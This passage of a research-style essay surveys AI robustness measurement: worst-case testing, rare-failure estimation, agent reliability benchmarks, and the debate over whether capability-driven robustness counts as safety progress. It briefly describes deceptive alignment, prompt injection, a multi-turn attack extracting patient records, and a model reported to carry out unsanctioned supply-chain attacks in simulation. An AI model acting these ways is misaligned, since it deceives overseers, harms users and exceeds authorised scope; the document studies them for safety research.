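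The third is deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for signs of whether it is in training or in use and behaves well only in training. Such a model would score excellently on tests that resemble training, however it behaved later. This possibility is more speculative than the others, but average performance on such tests could not rule it out.

### The case against relying on them

The *Pragmatic AI Safety* series criticised reasoning in the limit, meaning arguments about what would happen with unlimited capability or optimisation. Real attackers have limited time and money, so a defence that makes an attack a hundred times more expensive can prevent most attempts, even if it leaves some flaws. Reasoning in the limit could lead someone to dismiss that defence as worthless, on the grounds that a powerful enough search will find a flaw in any system.

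Taken literally, a worst-case target can also fail to distinguish between systems. If every available model fails on at least one input in a large set, they all have the same worst-case result. A company couldn't use that result to tell a model that takes an attacker a minute to break from one that takes a month.

A second criticism is that researchers often limit attackers to pixel changes too small to see, although few real attackers need their changes to be invisible. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers as a security problem must give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules apply. They consider a rough analysis of this kind the "bare minimum".

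Training for an unrealistic set of conditions can do harm as well as waste effort. Sagawa and colleagues warn that too broad a set produces overly pessimistic models, optimized for implausible cases.

Defenders of worst-case targets can accept much of this. Tseng and colleagues ask only for a program that avoids mistakes a human could easily correct and that attackers cannot reliably beat with little computing power. Ziegler and colleagues measure the time an attack takes and let attackers write any text they like. The attack on KataGo also meets Gilmer and colleagues' demand for realism better than invisible pixel changes do, since the adversary made only legal moves against a program that anyone could download.

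They can also reply that realism should not mean waiting for an attack to happen. People had played against KataGo and studied with it for years, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had discovered these weaknesses. Gilmer and colleagues agree that researchers should consider hypothetical future threats, but prefer a bias towards real ones.

Researchers can settle part of the dispute by stating the set of inputs and the attacker's budget. A critic could still object that the result is not a guarantee, because an attacker with more money may succeed. Whether this matters depends on how bad a single failure would be. If a spam filter fails once, its operator can fix it the next day, so making attacks expensive is a sensible goal. If nobody could undo the failure, expensive attacks are only partial reassurance, and the argument for a guarantee is stronger. None of the defences tested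 on Go programs or story filters came close to providing a guarantee.

### Estimating rare failures

Evaluators can also estimate the probability of a severe failure, even when it is too rare for ordinary tests to find. This estimate distinguishes a flaw that affects one request in a thousand from one that affects one in a billion, which a worst-case score does not. It also counts only severe failures, while an ordinary average includes minor ones.

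Wu and Hilton studied the problem in very small language models with one to four layers. They chose target words that a model would produce for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to learn the true probabilities. They limited their estimation methods to 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to be useful.

Some of their methods searched for inputs that produced the word and then corrected for the search by importance sampling. Others used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The main one of these, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the activations from each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that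 would produce the word.

The search methods were the most accurate, followed by QLD, and both did better than random sampling. But a search can only count the failures it finds. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any input into a scrambled string. Finding an input that produces a particular string is practically impossible, but the probability of that string is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Methods that don't need an example of the failure could in principle cover such cases, and a developer could train a model to lower the failure probability they estimate. Training a model to lower a search method's estimate amounts to adversarial training.

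The best method also depends on which errors are worse. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, where lower is better. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits a safety test, where they give false reassurance. But search methods often produce estimates of zero, for which the score is infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that nobody would know those probabilities in practice.

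Parulekar and Liu proposed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. They also introduced an estimator that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event could be six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance once the previous step has happened. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new estimator beat QLD on two of the three small models and nearly tied with it on the third. When underestimates counted much more, QLD could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A regulator worried about catastrophe and a company worried about false alarms might reasonably choose different methods.

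Single words from tiny models are a long way from harmful behaviour in a commercial system. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with Anthropic's Claude models and with behaviours such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals. A model's answers vary, so each query has some probability of producing the behaviour, even if the model refuses nearly every time. For n queries with probabilities pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

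1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

If each of 100,000 queries independently has a one in 100,000 chance of making a model fail, the probability of at least one failure is about 63%. A model can therefore be likely to fail on at least one query even if no single query is likely to make it fail.

The forecasts rely on a pattern among the most dangerous queries. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by the same factor. Suppose the highest probability is 0.01% among 100 queries and 0.1% among 1,000. The negative natural logarithms are 9.2 and 6.9, so the factor is 0.75. Applying that factor twice more gives 5.2 and 3.9, or highest probabilities of about 0.6% among 10,000 queries and 2% among 100,000. Jones and colleagues fitted this trend to the ten riskiest queries in a small test and extended it to as many as 1,000 times more queries.

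Forecasts of the riskiest of 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, this fell to 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from typical queries instead of the riskiest ones. This precision may be enough to warn a company that a failure is likely after release, but not to certify that a model is 99.9999% reliable.

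Jones and colleagues contrast forecasting with a search for the worst prompt, which can find failures too rare to happen in use and can miss others by looking in the wrong place. Forecasting assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries. This assumption can fail because attackers can change their queries after seeing how a model responds, and the team did not test what happens when it does. A forecast based on the original adversary's games against the defended KataGo would have put the risk near zero, shortly before a retrained adversary began to win.

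## Observations of current language models and agents

Between 2024 and late 2026, newer language models completed far more of the tasks that researchers gave them. Their reliability also improved, but more slowly on most measures. Most of the evidence comes from tests of successive released models. Because these models differ in size, training data and safety training at once, the tests can show how reliable newer models are, but not which change made them more reliable.

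### Reliability and accuracy in agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task from two benchmarks five times. GAIA's 165 tasks require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where an agent can issue refunds and change bookings. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the rest contain errors.

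They measured four aspects of reliability, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

| Aspect | What the team measured |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or users reword their instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results |
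| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

Rabanser and colleagues average three dimensions of reliability into an overall score. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. They did not test adversarial attacks.

If p is the share of successful attempts at a task, the outcome consistency for that task is (2p − 1)². In five attempts, five successes or five failures give 1, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that always fails at a task is therefore perfectly consistent, and its user can at least learn not to rely on it for that task.

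Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose steadily over 24 months while overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public results page, lists scores for all 15 agents, with accuracy between 16.7% and 80.0% and reliability between 0.69 and 0.87. Fitting straight lines to those scores gives these results, with reliability expressed in points out of 100:

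| Score | Correlation with accuracy | Gain for each 10 points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 54% | 1.2 points |
| Predictability | 93% | 5.9 points |
| Robustness | 31% | 0.7 points |
| Overall reliability | 92% | 2.6 points |

More accurate agents are thus almost always more reliable overall, but large gains in accuracy come with only small gains in reliability. About three quarters of the reliability gain comes from predictability, which the team calculates as one minus the Brier score. As with image classifiers, the Brier score improves when accuracy does. An agent that always reports complete confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so its score can rise without the agent getting any better at judging its own work. Some of the measured gain in reliability therefore only reflects the gain in accuracy.

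A better test of self-knowledge is whether an agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The tracker measures this by AUROC, which correlates only about 53% with accuracy. The most accurate agent has an AUROC of 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a task in more ways. Agents tended to choose similar actions on each attempt but take them in a different order. Most agents recovered well when tools failed. Rewording an instruction, for instance with typos and abbreviations, caused more trouble than tool failures, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the instruction can lead an agent to run a different web search.

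One objection is that high enough accuracy will make agents reliable, which is true as accuracy approaches 100%. An agent with average accuracy a has an average outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at 80% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be reliable but note that current agents are far from perfect. Until agents are much closer, two with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how predictably they fail.

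In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study's first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped mattering. They also point out that although reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, its progress is not necessarily slow. They expect the step from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as the step from 99% to 99.9%, so they reject a straight-line projection of the trend, which would bring agents to 100% reliability in about three years.

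The study's original consistency formula gave a task zero unless all attempts agreed, and agents could find GAIA's answers in a file or on websites that host the benchmark. After the team corrected both problems and added newer models, the general trend held. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. But the study covers only two benchmarks, each with one software setup, and includes only 26 customer service tasks. With so few tasks, the choice of tasks alone gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points for an agent that is right 80% of the time.

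### Succeeding half the time and four times in five

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before an agent becomes unlikely to complete it. Most of the tasks it uses involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert. They then fit a curve that predicts each agent's chance of success from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both lengths refer to the time a human expert would take, not the time the agent takes.

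The two horizons are far apart for both of these Anthropic models:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original task suite) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

The tasks Opus 4.5 completes 80% of the time are about 11 times shorter than those it completes half the time. For Mythos Preview, the gap is at least fivefold, but its exact size is unclear because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

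The 80% horizon is also about seven times longer for the newer model, so agents have become more likely to finish work of a given length. The paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. This conflicts less with Rabanser and colleagues' results than it seems to, because METR's horizons depend on the average success rate, while the Princeton scores are meant to capture what that average leaves out.

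The sevenfold figure is approximate because METR has since enlarged the task suite and corrected an error in how it fitted the curves. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the larger suite, most of the new values fell within the earlier confidence intervals.

The published horizons also give a rough idea of how far 80% is from high reliability. METR's curve is logistic, so an agent with a 50% horizon of H completes a task of length t with probability p, where

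ln(p / (1 − p)) = β log₂(H / t)

The two horizons for Opus 4.5 imply that β is about 0.41. On that curve, the agent would reach 90% success on tasks of about 7 minutes and 99% on tasks of about 7 seconds. The 99% figure is an extrapolation far beyond the data. METR says it doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

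With the same β, each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by 1.5. An agent that succeeds at a type of task 80% of the time would need its horizon to double about eight times to reach 99%, and nearly six more times to reach 99.9%. If horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, each additional nine of reliability will take about as long as the one before, as Rabanser and colleagues expect.

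Even a 99% success rate would be an average-case result. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, nobody is trying to make the agent fail, and a harmless failure counts the same as a deleted database. Success rates can also vary widely between the tasks being averaged. On tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in each group could avoid many of the failures, but the horizon doesn't show this.

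### Everyday tasks in late 2026

In November 2026 the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners released ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks for agents involving emails, calendars, spreadsheets and receipts. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, reports that agents using the leading models fail four in ten tasks on average. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, it succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

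If an agent succeeds in 60% of attempts, and always on the same tasks, it will complete 60% of the tasks in all three of three runs. If each attempt instead has an independent 60% chance of success, it will do so for only 22%. The success rate is the same in both cases, so repeated runs are needed to distinguish them. In the second case, a user who sees one good result has limited grounds for expecting another.

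Agents missed at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts and in about 10% of the attempts that otherwise produced the right result. In one task, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. A benchmark that checked only the final answer would have counted some of these attempts as successes.

ShellBench is too new to show a trend, and its scores depend partly on the software that connects a model to its tools. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% with one such program and 38.1% with another. A company could therefore raise or lower its reliability score by about 18 points without changing the model.

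### Larger models and altered inputs

Comparisons between sizes of the same model come closer to isolating the effect of scale. *FLUKE* (2025) altered school maths problems in 11 ways and measured how much this affected three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Lower scores are better. The score for spelling changes fell from 10 for the smallest model to 2 for both larger ones. Changes involving negation remained difficult, with scores of 22, 17 and 18 in order of model size. The averages over all 11 changes were 10.4, 3.8 and 5.4, so the 70-billion-parameter model was more robust overall than the largest one.

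In another comparison, robustness improved with model size while ordinary accuracy barely changed. A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, and software can split the same sentence into unusual chunks without changing its letters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested the effect of this on maths problems in several languages. Models with 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored 44 to 45 with the usual tokens, but random splitting lowered the smallest model's score by 21.1% and the largest model's by 16.2%.

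Measured against accuracy on the maths problems, this is a gain in effective robustness, but like CLIP's it came from ordinary capabilities work.

### More reasoning and resistance to attack

Some of the most encouraging results against attacks come from letting a model reason for longer before it answers (increasing its inference-time compute). *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that more reasoning made OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more robust to a variety of attacks. In many cases, with important exceptions, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero. The experiments used no adversarial training for these tasks and did not adapt the method to each attack. Because they varied the amount of reasoning within a given model, they are better evidence that reasoning improves robustness than a comparison between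 releases would be.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models can also become more robust with more reasoning. But when the intermediate reasoning was visible, more reasoning consistently made them less robust. One likely explanation is that each visible step is another chance to reveal something harmful, even if the final answer is a refusal.

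*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning does more to help a model resist attacks when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. In its experiments, reasoning helped most in models that were already fairly robust, and model size did not explain the difference. Even brief training on attacked data could therefore make later reasoning more effective. If this is right, ordinary capability methods and defensive training work best together, much as larger networks helped image classifiers most when combined with adversarial training.

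These studies have different results partly because they vary different things. A larger model, a model that reasons for longer and a newer release may all count as more capable, but only the newer release is likely to include new safety training. This may be one reason the negative jailbreak correlations from 2024, which were calculated across unrelated chat models, differ from the results for extra reasoning.

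The attacks differ as well. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition that offered security researchers from around the world money to make agents break their rules. The organisers kept adding successful kinds of attack to their tests. In one case, an attacker used several messages to make an assistant disclose another patient's medical records. Longer reasoning may defeat a known attack, but paid attackers can switch to another, as the adversaries did against KataGo. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes frontier models as still not robust to attack despite their growing capabilities.

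OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. OpenAI also says in its system card that Astra is better at staying within its authorised scope. But in September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models.

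Both findings can be true, because a model may respect limits more often in office work and less often in a simulated cyber operation. AISI's result may also partly reflect skill, because a weaker model that attempts such an attack and fails could look safer than a stronger one that succeeds. Astra and the earlier models differ in both capability and training, so the comparison cannot show whether Astra is more willing to attack or better at it.

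## Whether robustness gained through capability still counts as safety progress

Larger image classifiers and language models that reason for longer are often more robust, even when their developers mainly wanted to make them more capable. People who accept these results can still disagree about whether the added robustness counts as safety progress, partly because the word "differential" has at least four meanings.

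### Four meanings of "differential"

Ren and colleagues define differential safety progress as technical improvement that benefits a system's safety disproportionately compared with its other properties. But they also write that safety research should improve models "beyond the standard development trajectory", which compares progress with what would have happened anyway. Other researchers compare a robustness score with the usual trend, or ask how dangerous systems are once they reach a given level of capability.

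An invented case shows how far the answers can differ. A company uses an image classifier in its delivery robots. Among ordinary classifiers, each extra point of standard accuracy brings two points of accuracy in fog. The company's researchers find a new training method that a competitor has also found independently and will publish next month. The last column counts the most dangerous mistake, labelling a person as empty pavement.

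| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Accuracy in fog | People missed per 10,000 foggy pictures of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| Original network with the new method | 84% | 58% | 10 |
| Typical classifier with 84% accuracy | 84% | 58% | 20 |

The four meanings give these answers:

| Test | Comparison | Does the method count as progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Trend: is accuracy in fog higher than standard accuracy predicts? | 58%, with 58% predicted | No |
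| Ratio: did accuracy in fog rise by a larger proportion than standard accuracy? | 58/84 = 0.69, up from 50/80 = 0.63 | Yes |
| Default: would the gain have come anyway? | Yes, a month later | Hardly |
| Risk: is there less harm at the same capability? | 10 people missed instead of 20 | Yes |

Small changes to the facts would reverse some of these answers. If each extra point of standard accuracy came with only one extra point of accuracy in fog, the trend would predict 54%, and the method would be 4 points above it. If the competitor had needed five more years, the researchers would get credit under the default test for five years of better performance, even though the classifier would still be exactly on the trend. One way to measure that credit is the area between two curves, robustness over time with the research and without it. An eight-point difference comes to 0.7 point-years if it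 lasts one month and 40 if it lasts five years.

Taken literally, the ratio test is often too easy to pass. If robustness s and capability c rise together along a line with slope m, the ratio s/c rises whenever m is greater than s/c. In the 2019 ImageNetV2 results, the slope was 1.11 and every model scored lower on the new images than on the old ones, so s/c was below 1. Any improvement along that line raises the ratio, which was 0.78 for AlexNet and 0.87 for the best model. A claim that safety improved disproportionately therefore needs a stated baseline.

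The default test also needs a baseline, because "by default" can mean several things. *AN #80*, an edition of an AI alignment newsletter, summarises interviews with four researchers who were optimistic that AI safety would be solved by default, partly because they expected the existing machine learning community to try to fix the problem as evidence of it grew. Their default therefore includes a great deal of deliberate safety work. A robustness benchmark might add a lot compared with a world where nobody worked on robustness, but nothing compared with one where other researchers would soon have built a similar benchmark.

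Some researchers make a similar argument about systems that learn to exploit flaws in the network that scores them. If people keep checking the system's output and correcting the scoring network, each flaw requires extra rounds of correction, which companies have a commercial reason to reduce. Much of the needed robustness might then come by default, as long as people can recognise bad output.

Comparisons across models mostly apply the trend test. They can't settle the default test, because we can't observe how the field would have developed without the benchmarks. They address the risk test only if the score tracks real harm.

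### The dispute over avoiding externalities

In January 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told an interviewer that people treat AI capabilities and alignment as separate directions when "they're almost the same thing". According to *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*, he said progress on capabilities had helped make systems safer, and vice versa.

Two people then debated the minimal-externality rule in the comments on the transcript. The critic was apparently Paul Christiano, since another commenter mentions the critic's early work on human feedback. The defender was apparently Hendrycks, who had helped propose the rule, since the defender's comments repeat whole passages of his 2022 essays.

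The critic disagreed with Altman about systems that try to cause harm. The risk test applies to these systems, because what matters is how safe they are when they reach a given level of capability. The critic argued that making them smarter sooner doesn't help, since the weaker systems were never going to kill anyone. The critic did agree that faster progress can reduce accidents caused by mistakes, because a smarter system is less likely to crash a car or start a war by misreading the strategic situation. But the critic thought such accidents made up only a small part of the potential harm from OpenAI's research.

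The critic also thought it would be a bad idea to avoid all safety work that improves capabilities, and gave robustness as a leading example. Unreliability prevents companies from using machine learning in many products, so any work that makes practical systems more robust will make them more valuable. Researchers who avoided such work would give up realistic approaches to safety in exchange for small delays. The critic proposed weighing the two effects:

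value of a project = safety progress − X × acceleration of AI

X is the amount of safety progress needed to offset one unit of acceleration. The critic preferred a project with 10 units of safety and 1 of capabilities to one with 1 unit of safety and none of capabilities, where a unit is an advance that takes a similar amount of labour to find. If one unit of capabilities causes one unit of acceleration, the larger project is better when 10 − X > 1, or X < 9. A strict ban on externalities would favour the smaller project whatever the value of X. Ranking projects by their ratio of safety to capabilities would also favour the smaller project, because it adds no capabilities.

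The defender agreed that the balance between safety and capabilities is what ultimately matters, but thought researchers should not try to calculate it case by case. The defender argued that researchers are uncertain about the effects of their work, face competition and strong incentives to build more powerful models, and can talk themselves into believing that a project they like is safe. Because the field has many people, the defender thought researchers would make better decisions if they had an explicit goal of measurably avoiding externalities. The critic replied that the question should be quantitative, and that the safety community had not produced reasonable-looking estimates to justify so much emphasis on externalities.

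The defender distinguished making a product more commercially valuable from making it more generally capable. A safer system may sell better and make some risks arrive sooner, but the defender considered this effect very small compared with that of direct work on capabilities. If any effect on investment were disqualifying, public discussion of AI risk would also be harmful, because it draws attention to AI.

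The defender holds that researchers can measure general capabilities. For example, ImageNet accuracy predicts how well a vision model does on many other tasks, and adversarial robustness research usually lowers that accuracy. If improving adversarial robustness ever became the best way to raise ImageNet accuracy, the defender argues, many capabilities researchers would start working on it, and safety researchers should then work on something else.

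The critic was more sympathetic to a narrower rule, that safety researchers shouldn't build larger models just to study safety problems sooner. That work advances capabilities deliberately, and most of its value would still be available once more capable models exist. A permanent ban on externalities would do more harm, because some useful safety work would never happen.

### How the two arguments fit the evidence

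The controlled tests of adversarial training and Outlier Exposure give good support to the defender's claim that robustness work need not make models more capable. But side effects on capability are harder to measure than the defender suggests, because adversarial training can lower a network's ImageNet accuracy and still make it a better starting point for other tasks.

AdvProp, which used adversarial examples to raise ImageNet accuracy, is a partial test of the advice to move on. Its gains were too small to make it the best way to improve accuracy. But the AdvProp paper reported no results for accuracy under attack, which shows what could happen if capabilities researchers took over the area. They may develop only the parts of robustness that raise accuracy and leave the security problem as neglected as before.

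The advice to move on is also about what safety researchers should work on. They get little credit under the default test for work that others will do anyway, even though the resulting classifiers are just as robust.

The evidence on commercial value is mixed. Agents that fail many everyday tasks are less useful, which supports the critic. But adversarial training reduces accuracy, which keeps its externality low and also discourages companies from using it. Outlier Exposure avoids that loss of accuracy, so a method can have low externalities and still be useful in practice.

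Neither side had good evidence about how much safety work speeds up AI progress. The critic guessed that if a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored its side effects on capabilities, they would speed up overall progress by less than 1%, so a development that would otherwise take ten years would arrive at most about five weeks sooner. The critic guessed that adding 10% more people to work directly on capabilities would speed up progress by perhaps 3%, or about three and a half months over the same period. The speedup would be less than 10% because researchers get in one another's way and progress also depends on computing power. The critic called this a rough argument that could be wrong in particular cases.

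The main dispute was over ChatGPT. The defender argued that InstructGPT, built by an alignment team at OpenAI, had led to ChatGPT much sooner and brought billions of dollars into AI. InstructGPT used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The critic attributed the publicity to OpenAI's decision to let anyone use ChatGPT for free. Anthropic had trained a very similar system long before and used it for research with almost no publicity.

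Altman's account in the interview partly supports the critic. He said the model behind ChatGPT had been available to outside developers for about ten months, and that a good user experience made a difference. But one commenter pointed out that OpenAI had long forbidden most interesting uses of chatbots, which may help explain why nobody else built one. The ten-month gap also doesn't isolate the effect of human feedback, since the earlier model may already have benefited from it.

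In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that RLHF was not very important to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. A commenter recalled that he had earlier thought RLHF unlikely to have as large an effect as it did through ChatGPT, because capabilities researchers would have worked on it more if it were commercially important. The commenter admitted that this memory might be wrong. If it is right, the case is a reason not to assume that a method has little commercial value because few capabilities researchers work on it.

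Estimates of the effect's size were guesses. Elsewhere in the discussion, a commenter thought it plausible that ChatGPT had led to $10 billion of investment, and another guess put total AI investment in 2023 between $200 billion and $500 billion. Together these imply that ChatGPT accounted for 2% to 5% of the total, but that is not RLHF's share, and neither share is much evidence about the effect of a corruption benchmark for image classifiers.

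It is also unclear how bad lost time would be. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Christiano said that faster AI progress might leave society less prepared for advanced AI, but that AI might also help with other existential risks. He was therefore highly uncertain about the overall effect. If faster progress were neutral, X would be zero and externalities would not matter.

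*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, by Conjecture, an AI company concerned with alignment, takes the opposite side and directly criticises Christiano's post. It rejects the argument that advancing capabilities matters little if others would soon do similar work. Conjecture thinks the harms are much larger than they appear and that merely plausible arguments for advancing capabilities aren't enough. It wants strong evidence before anyone accepts an externality, while the critic of the minimal-externality rule wants a calculation before anyone gives up useful safety work. Neither side has much data, so the answer depends largely on which side has to prove its case.

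### Reliability as safety, whatever its cause

On one view, preventing ordinary failures is safety work regardless of which technique prevents them. If a hospital's diagnostic model misses fewer tumours, patients are safer whether safety researchers or capabilities researchers improved it.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) questioned the close association between AI safety and existential risk by comparing it with the research in 383 peer-reviewed papers published up to November 2023. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, Kasirzadeh argues that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines the engineers who already fix brittle systems and can persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations. She wants researchers to keep unlikely catastrophes in view while giving priority to risks they can already measure and reduce.

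On this view, the robustness gains of a classifier such as ResNet-50 would count as safety progress. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on ImageNet-C mostly because it is more accurate in general, but someone who relies on a camera in fog still benefits.

This is a good reason to call the newer classifier safer, but a weaker reason to fund the research behind it as safety research, because companies may already be paying for the same improvement. A hospital choosing a model and a charity choosing a project can therefore use different criteria without contradicting each other.

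Fewer failures per use may still mean more failures in total. Suppose a system handles a million tasks a day and fails on 1%, which is 10,000 failures. A better version fails on 0.5%, but companies now give it three million tasks a day, so it fails 15,000 times. Whether people are safer depends on who did the extra two million tasks before. If human workers did them with a 1% failure rate, combined failures fell from 30,000 to 15,000. If nobody did them, failures rose by half.

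Greater capability also lets malicious users do more, as Ren and colleagues point out. Reliability can make this worse, because criminals also benefit from a tool that works every time. Suppose accidents cause 100 units of harm a year and misuse causes 20, and that a more capable system halves the harm from accidents and doubles the harm from misuse. Total harm falls from 120 to 90. If misuse had instead caused 80 units, the same change would raise total harm from 180 to 210.

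Misuse is a minor concern for a classifier that reads road signs, so lower error is a good measure of its safety. For a general-purpose agent that can write software and attack computer networks, higher accuracy reduces accidental mistakes but also raises the potential harm from misuse. A robustness benchmark measures only part of the reduction in accidental mistakes.

Altman made a similar distinction in the interview. He thought decades of experience with safety engineering would carry over, imperfectly, to narrow uses of AI such as autonomous vehicles. He said more general systems needed their own safety processes because the stakes are so high and irreversible situations are so easy to imagine.

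### Indirect benefits to the field

A benchmark whose scores mostly follow capability could still have made AI safer by helping researchers develop methods and standards, or by bringing people into the field. Some of these claims have much more evidence than others.

The best evidence of safety progress is in methods. Hendrycks and Gimpel's simple detector became a baseline for later work on anomaly detection, and Outlier Exposure improved on it by a large margin in controlled tests. Comparisons across classifiers also produced the measure of effective robustness. The papers document these tools and their results, but they don't show how long the tools would have taken to appear without the benchmarks, or how often companies use them in products.

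There is less evidence that better research standards followed. Even the X-Risk Sheets that Hendrycks and Mazeika completed leave out the capability measurements they had recommended. Some later studies, including the one on safetywashing, carefully measure how safety scores relate to capability, but there are too few to show that this has become standard practice.

The claim that benchmarks built a research community is mostly assertion. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, so a substantial literature exists, but that count doesn't show why researchers took up the subject or whether those who began with image benchmarks went on to work on more serious risks.

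Christiano similarly argues that practical work on human feedback builds expertise, which informs alignment research and makes later methods easier to implement. Proposals such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a human judge, use many of the same technical ingredients as RLHF. This overlap makes his claim plausible, but it rests on his experience rather than on a comparison of research groups with and without such practice. Applying the claim to robustness benchmarks also requires assuming that skills learned on image classifiers are useful for other systems.

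Any indirect benefit has to be weighed against the other work researchers could have done with the same time. Gilmer and colleagues' criticism of attacks limited to invisible pixel changes suggests that some of that time went to threats that few real systems face.

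## What a robustness metric would need in order to track safety

A robustness metric tracks safety if systems with better scores do less harm in use. Many of the scores described so far can improve without any reduction in harm. The test may count harmless errors, the model may only have become more capable, or nobody may have searched hard enough for failures. These problems suggest five requirements for a better metric.

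### Five requirements

The metric should be designed around a specific harm. Ordinary accuracy counts misreading a 30 km/h sign as 80 the same as misreading an 80 km/h sign as 30, although the first mistake may cause a car to hit someone and the second mostly annoys its passengers. Once researchers name the harm, they can decide which mistakes to count and check whether the score predicts those mistakes.

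A robustness metric should also measure something distinct from general capability, at least when it is used to decide which research to fund, because companies will pay for capability anyway. Ren and colleagues, in their 2024 study of safetywashing, would still count it as a success if a safety technique made robustness rise with scale, because researchers could then work on something else. A high correlation between robustness and capability can therefore mean either that the benchmark never measured anything distinct or that the problem is on its way to being solved.

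A useful metric has to stay accurate when people search for its weak points, whether they are attackers or developers training a model towards a high score. The defended version of KataGo won every game against a saved attack but was still easy to beat with other attacks.

The worst failures are often rare, so the test needs enough cases, or a targeted enough search, to detect a change in how often they happen. After training, Ziegler and colleagues' story filter did no better on ordinary test data, although attackers needed twice as long to beat it.

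Finally, researchers need to repeat the test and recalculate its correlation with capability as models change. Ren and colleagues recommend this whenever developers add new training techniques, such as refusal or adversarial training.

### Why a low correlation is not enough

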